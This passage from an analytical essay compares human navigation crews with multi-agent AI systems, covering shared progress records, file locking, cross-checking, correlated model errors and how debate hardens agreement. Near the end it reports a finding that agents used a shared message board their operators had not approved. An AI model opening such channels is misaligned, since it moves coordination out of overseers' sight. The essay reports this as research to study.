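Anthropic published its account of the research assistant a day later and reached a partly different conclusion. It reported large gains from dividing work on questions with many independent parts. It agreed that such teams are poorly suited to tasks in which all the workers need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and said this included most programming. The lead's early instructions also caused trouble of the kind Yan described. When the lead gave a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one worker investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two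 others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic responded by having the lead give each worker a goal, a format for the answer, advice on sources and a clear boundary.

The navigation team shows why such instructions can sometimes replace a shared history. Neither bearing taker needs to know what the other is doing, because the Navy has already settled every choice that could bring them into conflict, such as the reference direction and the timing. If the workers in Yan's example had a sheet with the art style, the screen size and the bird's rate of fall, most of their conflicts would disappear. But it is hard to write that sheet before anyone has tried to build the game. The Navy developed its conventions over generations of voyages, whereas a new program may need choices that nobody foresees. Yan's objection is therefore stronger for new designs than for work with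 settled standards.

In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) cites evidence that models make worse decisions as their context windows fill, so a worker with everyone's history may do its own part less well. He also revised his advice. Cognition now runs several workers on one task, but finds this works best when only one of them writes and the others contribute advice or checks. One adviser is a stronger model that the writer consults on difficult points. A partial account of the situation could mislead it, and Cognition found that copying the writer's whole context to it was a reasonable solution.

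Cognition also has a manager divide larger jobs among several workers, and has run into problems familiar from human crews. Managers wrongly assumed that the others had the same information. Workers did not send messages to be passed on to one another until Cognition worked specifically on this. According to Yan, how a worker should report a discovery that ought to change the others' work is still unsolved. On the *Palau*, the plotter's discovery about deviation reached the bearing timer because the two stood within earshot.

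### What developers measured

The available figures come mostly from the companies that built the systems:

| Comparison | Result | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| One Claude Opus 4 worker, against an Opus 4 lead with several Claude Sonnet 4 workers (Anthropic) | The team did 90.2% better on an internal test of research questions | The amount of text the models processed |
| Twenty coding workers that shared one coordination file with locks (Lin) | They got through as much as two or three workers | No comparison group with a different record |
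| Workers of equal rank, against planners and workers with separate roles (Lin) | Workers of equal rank made little progress on hard problems, while the later design ran hundreds at once | Roles, instructions and the way of assigning tasks |
| Workers with an original tool description, against workers with a rewritten one (Anthropic) | Tasks took 40% less time with the new description | Anthropic does not say how many tasks it timed |

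The 90.2% figure is weak evidence about the value of shared records, because most of the team's advantage may come from reading more. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team processes nearly four times as much text as one agent. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, token count alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. A fairer comparison would give a single worker as many tokens as the team, spread over successive sessions with a good notes file.

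Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments at Cursor, which makes a programming tool, where AI workers of equal rank coordinated through a shared file. Each worker checked the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A worker had to lock the file before changing it, so that two could not claim the same task. Some workers held locks too long or forgot to release them, and others changed the file without a lock. A team of twenty had the throughput of two or three, mostly because workers spent so much time waiting.

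Carlini's 16 workers also used locks, apparently without this delay, probably because each lock covered one task. A worker who found a task taken could choose another immediately, whereas Cursor's workers had to queue for one file that they all needed. Cursor's file was like a flight strip board that only one controller could touch at a time. But the two companies used different instructions and projects, and Carlini did not report how long his workers waited, so this explanation needs testing.

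Cursor then let workers read the file freely and rejected a change only if someone else had altered the file in the meantime. This was more robust, but workers avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The company next split the work into roles: planners studied the code and created tasks, workers carried them out without coordinating with one another, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to go on. This system wrote a web browser of more than a million lines in close to a week, with few conflicts between changes. Lin adds that the wording of the instructions to the models mattered more than the choice of model or harness, so it is hard to credit the improvement to the roles alone.

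Yan points out that, unlike most software, the browser and the compiler had a simple way to verify success. A worker with an incomplete record can still learn from a failed test what remains to be done, so these projects may make record-keeping look more effective than it usually is.

### Three properties of the speed card

A pilot can rely on a speed card because it lists each speed beside the weight and flap setting it applies to, both pilots can see it, and nobody can change it by accident. Each property has a counterpart in records for model workers, though some of these counterparts have more evidence behind them than others.

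A number or instruction is risky without the condition it depends on, as with the three-degree correction on the *Palau*. If a progress file says "use the older library" but omits the reason, there is no way to tell in a later session whether the advice still applies. Anthropic's feature list keeps instructions and conditions together. Its entry for the new-chat button describes what the button should do, gives five steps for testing it and records whether it passes. Similarly, Carlini's rule is to put the word ERROR and its cause on one line.

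The best evidence on this property comes from the tool descriptions. Anthropic had a model use a flawed tool dozens of times and rewrite its description to help others avoid the mistakes. Later workers finished their tasks in 40% less time. The description is a record that one worker leaves for others, and explaining how to use a tool includes explaining its conditions. Anthropic did not test whether including the conditions caused the gain, which may have come from clearer wording in general.

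A record that everyone can see prevents duplicated work only if workers read it and keep it up to date. All of Cursor's workers could see its coordination file, and the design still failed. Showing workers too much can also cause problems. Anthropic's early research workers distracted one another with too many updates, and Carlini had his test program print very little because useless text uses up the context window. A pilot looks at one page of the booklet at a time, and model workers probably also need a short summary that points to longer files.

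The third property, resistance to accidental change, has only modest support. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, ericfode's summary of Anthropic's work, reports that models were less likely to overwrite or corrupt a progress record in JSON, a strict format of labelled fields, than one in Markdown, which is ordinary text with light formatting. AI Engineer (2026) also prefers JSON for the feature list. An append-only log gives stronger protection because workers cannot alter earlier entries. Neither JSON nor an append-only log prevents a worker from marking a broken feature as passing.

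The value of any such record can also change with the model, whereas the speed card has lasted for decades partly because pilots' memories have not changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as its context window filled up, so Anthropic's harness restarted it with an empty window. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, and Anthropic called the restarts "dead weight". A study of notes files might similarly give advice that is wrong for models released a year later.

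An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would give one model the same programming task many times, with a fixed total number of tokens, and vary only the record that each session leaves for the next. The record would be free notes, a structured list with conditions, or the same list without the conditions. They would count finished features, repeated work and false claims of completion. If half the runs succeeded with free notes and 70% with the full list, they would need about 93 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At Carlini's average of $10 a session and ten sessions a run, comparing those two groups would cost about $18,600, slightly less than building the compiler cost.

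## Cross-checking among AI model workers

A shared file passes on mistakes as reliably as correct results. Navigation teams catch nearly all of their errors, largely because sailors have done one another's jobs and can see and hear one another's work. Workers that are copies of one model have even more knowledge in common, since each has learned the same things and could do any part of the task.

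Copies of a model, however, can't overhear a colleague or glance at the chart as sailors can. They are also more likely than sailors to repeat one another's mistakes, because a page that misleads one copy may well mislead the next, while two sailors who misread a scale will usually misread it differently.

### A wrong figure in a shared file

Suppose a team of model workers is reviewing a company that a client may buy. The first worker reads the annual accounts, which print two years side by side, and takes the revenue from the wrong column. It writes $42 million in a shared file, which was the revenue for 2024. The figure for 2025 is $48 million. Three later workers use the file and never open the accounts:

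- One calculates the profit margin. The profit was $6 million, so the margin should be 12.5%, but the worker gets 14.3%.
- Another checks a loan agreement that limits the company's debt to half its revenue. The company owes $22 million, which is below the true limit of $24 million. The file implies a limit of $21 million, so the worker reports a breach that has not happened.
- The last writes the summary and repeats the $42 million.

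The client receives three consistent statements that all depend on a single reading of the accounts. Seifert and Hutchins list four conditions for catching an error, and each fails at least partly here.

The workers cannot detect the error from the file, because it contains only the number. They would need the accounts or another document that mentions 2025 revenue.

The other workers can read accounts as well as the first worker can, but they have no specific expectation of what this company earned. The wrong figure is also plausible, because it was correct a year earlier. A plotter can compare a bearing with the position projected from the last fix. A worker with the previous year's report could make a similar comparison, and revenue of exactly $42 million two years running would look odd.

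A recorder on a ship may listen to the plotter in a spare moment, but a model worker's session lasts only as long as its task, so it will usually check a figure only if the task includes checking.

The workers are also poorly placed to question the $42 million, because they treat it as an input to their calculations and not as a claim about the accounts. The worker with the loan agreement is the most likely to question it, since a breach is surprising. But its job is to find breaches, so it may simply report one.

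If later workers could open the accounts, they could check the figures, but another copy of the same model might choose the same wrong column. Suppose a worker misreads one such table in ten and the team corrects an error whenever two readings differ. If the second reader's mistakes were independent of the first's, at most 1% of the figures would stay wrong. If the second reader repeated the first one's mistake six times out of ten, 6% would stay wrong.

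### What the lead never sees

The closest experiment to this case is by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*. They took 11 document-review tasks from a benchmark for legal work and changed a recurring number in some of the documents but not in others, which produced 73 conflicts. The models had ordinary instructions to write a report on warning signs, with no hint of the changes. A report passed only if it pointed out the conflict and compared the two numbers accurately. Three models did every task twice under each of three arrangements, with roughly equal spending:

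| Arrangement | Someone read both numbers | Both numbers reached the lead | Report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| The lead may read documents and may use workers | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Workers read the documents and the lead may not | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

When the lead could not open the documents, the team read more of the conflicting pairs, but the lead received far fewer. Workers reported both numbers for only 35.2% of the pairs they had collectively read. A worker who has seen only one revenue figure has no reason to think it notable and may leave it out of its summary.

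The team also flagged more conflicts when one worker had read both numbers. It flagged 34.2% of these, compared with 22.5% for a single agent on the same cases. When different workers had read the numbers, the team flagged only 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for the single agent. Even when both numbers reached the lead, it flagged 72.2% of the conflicts if one contributor had supplied both, but only 17.1% if they came from separate contributors.

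Zhang and colleagues did not choose which worker read which number, so the pairs that one worker read may also have been easier to compare. Comparing with a single agent on the same cases reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The middle row of the table is also weaker evidence for teamwork than it seems, because two of the three models used workers in fewer than half of runs, and for each of these models the workers reported both numbers in only 1 of 146 cases. The third model used workers in every run and flagged 30.1% of the conflicts, compared with 15.8% when it worked alone.

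### Different models, same wrong answer

Developers might use a different model as the checker, hoping it will not repeat the first model's mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

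On the smaller leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, where most questions had nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Copies of one model would presumably agree even more often.

Choosing a model from another company helps only a little. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly stated connection chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, so a developer would have gained almost nothing by pairing them for variety.

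Some of this agreement may come from the tests rather than the models. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on an answer that is marked as an error. This could also help explain why more accurate models agree more.

Shared mistakes also affect models that grade other models' work. When Kim, Garg and colleagues graded models against one model's answers instead of the answer key, the scores were too high for models less accurate than that one, especially those from the same company. Similarly, if a worker reported $42 million from the wrong column of the accounts, a grader that had picked the same column would mark the figure as correct.

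A majority vote among equally good lookouts gains nothing if they always make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 AI models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often discarded a correct answer. A checker who could look up the law might have found it.

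### How arrangements contain or spread errors

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven popular multi-agent systems and sorted their failures into 14 kinds. In the April 2025 version, 21.3% of the failures came from gaps in checking the work, 36.9% from misalignment between agents, and the rest from the design of the system. The published version covers more than 1,600 records of runs. People developed the categories from 150 of them and agreed closely on how to apply them (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). A language model then helped label the records at scale.

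These shares do not measure how many failures a checker would have prevented, and the fixes that Cemri and colleagues tried brought limited gains. The models were also older, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case similar to the invented one. Agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

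Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from three companies. They kept the instructions, tools and total amount of text the same. The teams differed in who could communicate:

| Arrangement | Who communicates | Tasks completed | Average turns | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
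| Single agent | Nobody | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Each worker sends its result to a final step that joins them without comparing them | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Centralised | Workers report to a lead, which checks and combines their work | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | Every worker talks to every other | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | Workers report to a lead and also talk to one another | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

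The last column's figures, 17 for independent workers and about 4 for workers with a lead, measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of failed tasks. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimated these figures from records of the runs, and they estimate that failed tasks increased by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average completion rates imply a factor of about 1.2 for independent workers (63.0% failed, compared with 53.4% for the single agent) and almost no increase for the other teams. Error amplification did not significantly predict performance once the researchers allowed for other differences between the arrangements.

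The independent teams had no check, because their final step did not compare the workers' results. The experiment therefore supports having some check over having none, but is weaker evidence about which kind is best. A lead reduced omissions of earlier information by up to two-thirds, but numerical mistakes, the kind in the invented case, by only about a quarter. Hybrid teams made more numerical mistakes than single agents, and their elaborate procedures caused additional coordination failures.

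The task mattered more than how the workers were organised. Centralised teams scored 63.1% on financial analysis, where workers could study separate sources at the same time, compared with 34.9% for single agents. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on planning tasks in a game, where each step depended on the last.

### Whether discussion produces premature agreement

Workers can also check one another by discussion. In Hutchins's simulation, early and persuasive communication pushed a group towards whatever its first impressions favoured. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested discussion among three copies of one model. Each copy first answered a question alone. In every later round, it read the other two copies' answers and reasoning and then answered again. In a comparison condition, the copies had the same number of rounds but saw only their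 own earlier answers, so any difference came from the discussion and not from the extra processing. The main runs had three later rounds on 2,400 questions, and the researchers repeated the experiment with three small, openly available models:

| Measure | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after discussion, compared with a vote on the first answers | +1.2 points | +0.5 (inconclusive) | +1.2 |
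| Unanimous wrong answers, compared with copies that did not talk | +3.1 points | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Changed answers already settled before the copy wrote any reasoning, with discussion | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| The same, without discussion | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

For the last two rows, the researchers took copies that had changed their answers and made them answer again before writing any reasoning in that round. With discussion, about half or more still gave their new answer. Their written reasoning then often defended a choice they had already made, so a developer reading it may overestimate how carefully a copy weighed the others' arguments.

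Discussion made the groups' agreement less informative without making the groups less accurate. If the correlation between three voters' correctness is *ρ*, their votes are equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2*ρ*) independent votes. After twelve rounds on questions where they had at first disagreed, the copies that talked were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent votes, a correlation of 0.90 or more. The silent copies were equivalent to between 1.70 and 2.10, a correlation of 0.21 to 0.38.

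On a chart, a large triangle is a sign that something is wrong. Disagreement among the copies is a similar sign, but discussion mostly removed it without finding the error. When the copies began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, they chose the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. In those cases, a majority vote would have given the same answer and left the disagreement visible.

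These results fit Hutchins's claim that communication reduces the variety of views in a group. They don't test his claim about timing, because every copy answered alone before it communicated with the others, and no new evidence arrived later. The models were also much smaller than the ones companies use for long projects.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites an argument by Choi and colleagues that when identical agents exchange information equally, their average belief is not expected to move closer to the truth. It also cites a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate reaches the truth if the starting point is correct. The two claims are compatible if discussion mainly strengthens the view a group already favours.

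Two other experiments show that more agreement does not always mean more accuracy. In *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (2025), copies of a very small model agreed more and more as debate went from two rounds to six, while their accuracy stalled or fell. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents agreed more often on questions of opinion when their instructions described friendly relations between them. On factual questions, it reports that agents could agree more often but be right less often when they agreed.

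One could test Hutchins's claim directly by giving three copies of a model the same documents one at a time and varying when they first talk. The first document would favour the wrong conclusion in half the cases and the right one in the rest. On his account, teams that talk right after the first document should respond less to later documents, and should do worse than late talkers when the first document is misleading. They might do better when it favours the right conclusion. If early talkers corrected themselves as soon as the later documents arrived, the simulation's strong confirmation bias would not apply to these models.

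Designers cannot assume that agents talk only when and where the design allows. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents had used a shared message board their operators had not approved.

### Checks worth testing

A ship that assigns a qualified navigator to watch the others loses one of its best plotters. A developer can start another copy of the model, so an outside checker adds only the text it processes. That can still be a lot of text, since the centralised teams took almost four times as many turns as a single agent. The lead in those teams also handed out the work, so unlike a ship's evaluator, it was not an outside checker. A fair test would compare a team whose lead does the checking with a team that has a separate checker with no other task, and give both the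 same total budget.

The information a checker sees probably matters more than who the checker is. A checker that reads just the shared file can confirm only that everyone copied $42 million correctly. One that also has the accounts could find the error, but it may look for $42 million and find it in the wrong column, much as bearing takers may read the number they expect. It would be safer to give the checker only the accounts and the question, then compare its answer with the file. Researchers could measure the difference by running all three kinds of check on the same files.

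Such a test should use errors that copies of the model have actually made. If researchers inserted random wrong numbers, a copy that had the accounts would probably catch most of them, because nothing on the page would lead it to the same numbers. The test would then overstate how good copies are at checking.

Using a different model is easy to test in the same way, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 13 teams of mixed models on a web-research task. Mixed teams with a lead scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, and mixed teams that talked freely scored only 2 points higher. But these teams did not use the second model specifically as a checker, and a weaker model could still be useful in that role if its mistakes were different enough from the stronger model's.

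Giving workers different sources may work better than using different models. A confusing table in the accounts cannot mislead a worker who takes the revenue from the company's tax return, just as haze over one landmark does not affect a bearing on another. But someone has to compare the two figures, and the leads in the document-review experiment usually missed conflicts between numbers from separate contributors. If each worker recorded its figure with the year and the source document, an ordinary program could compare the entries and flag any that differed, while the workers stayed independent of each other.
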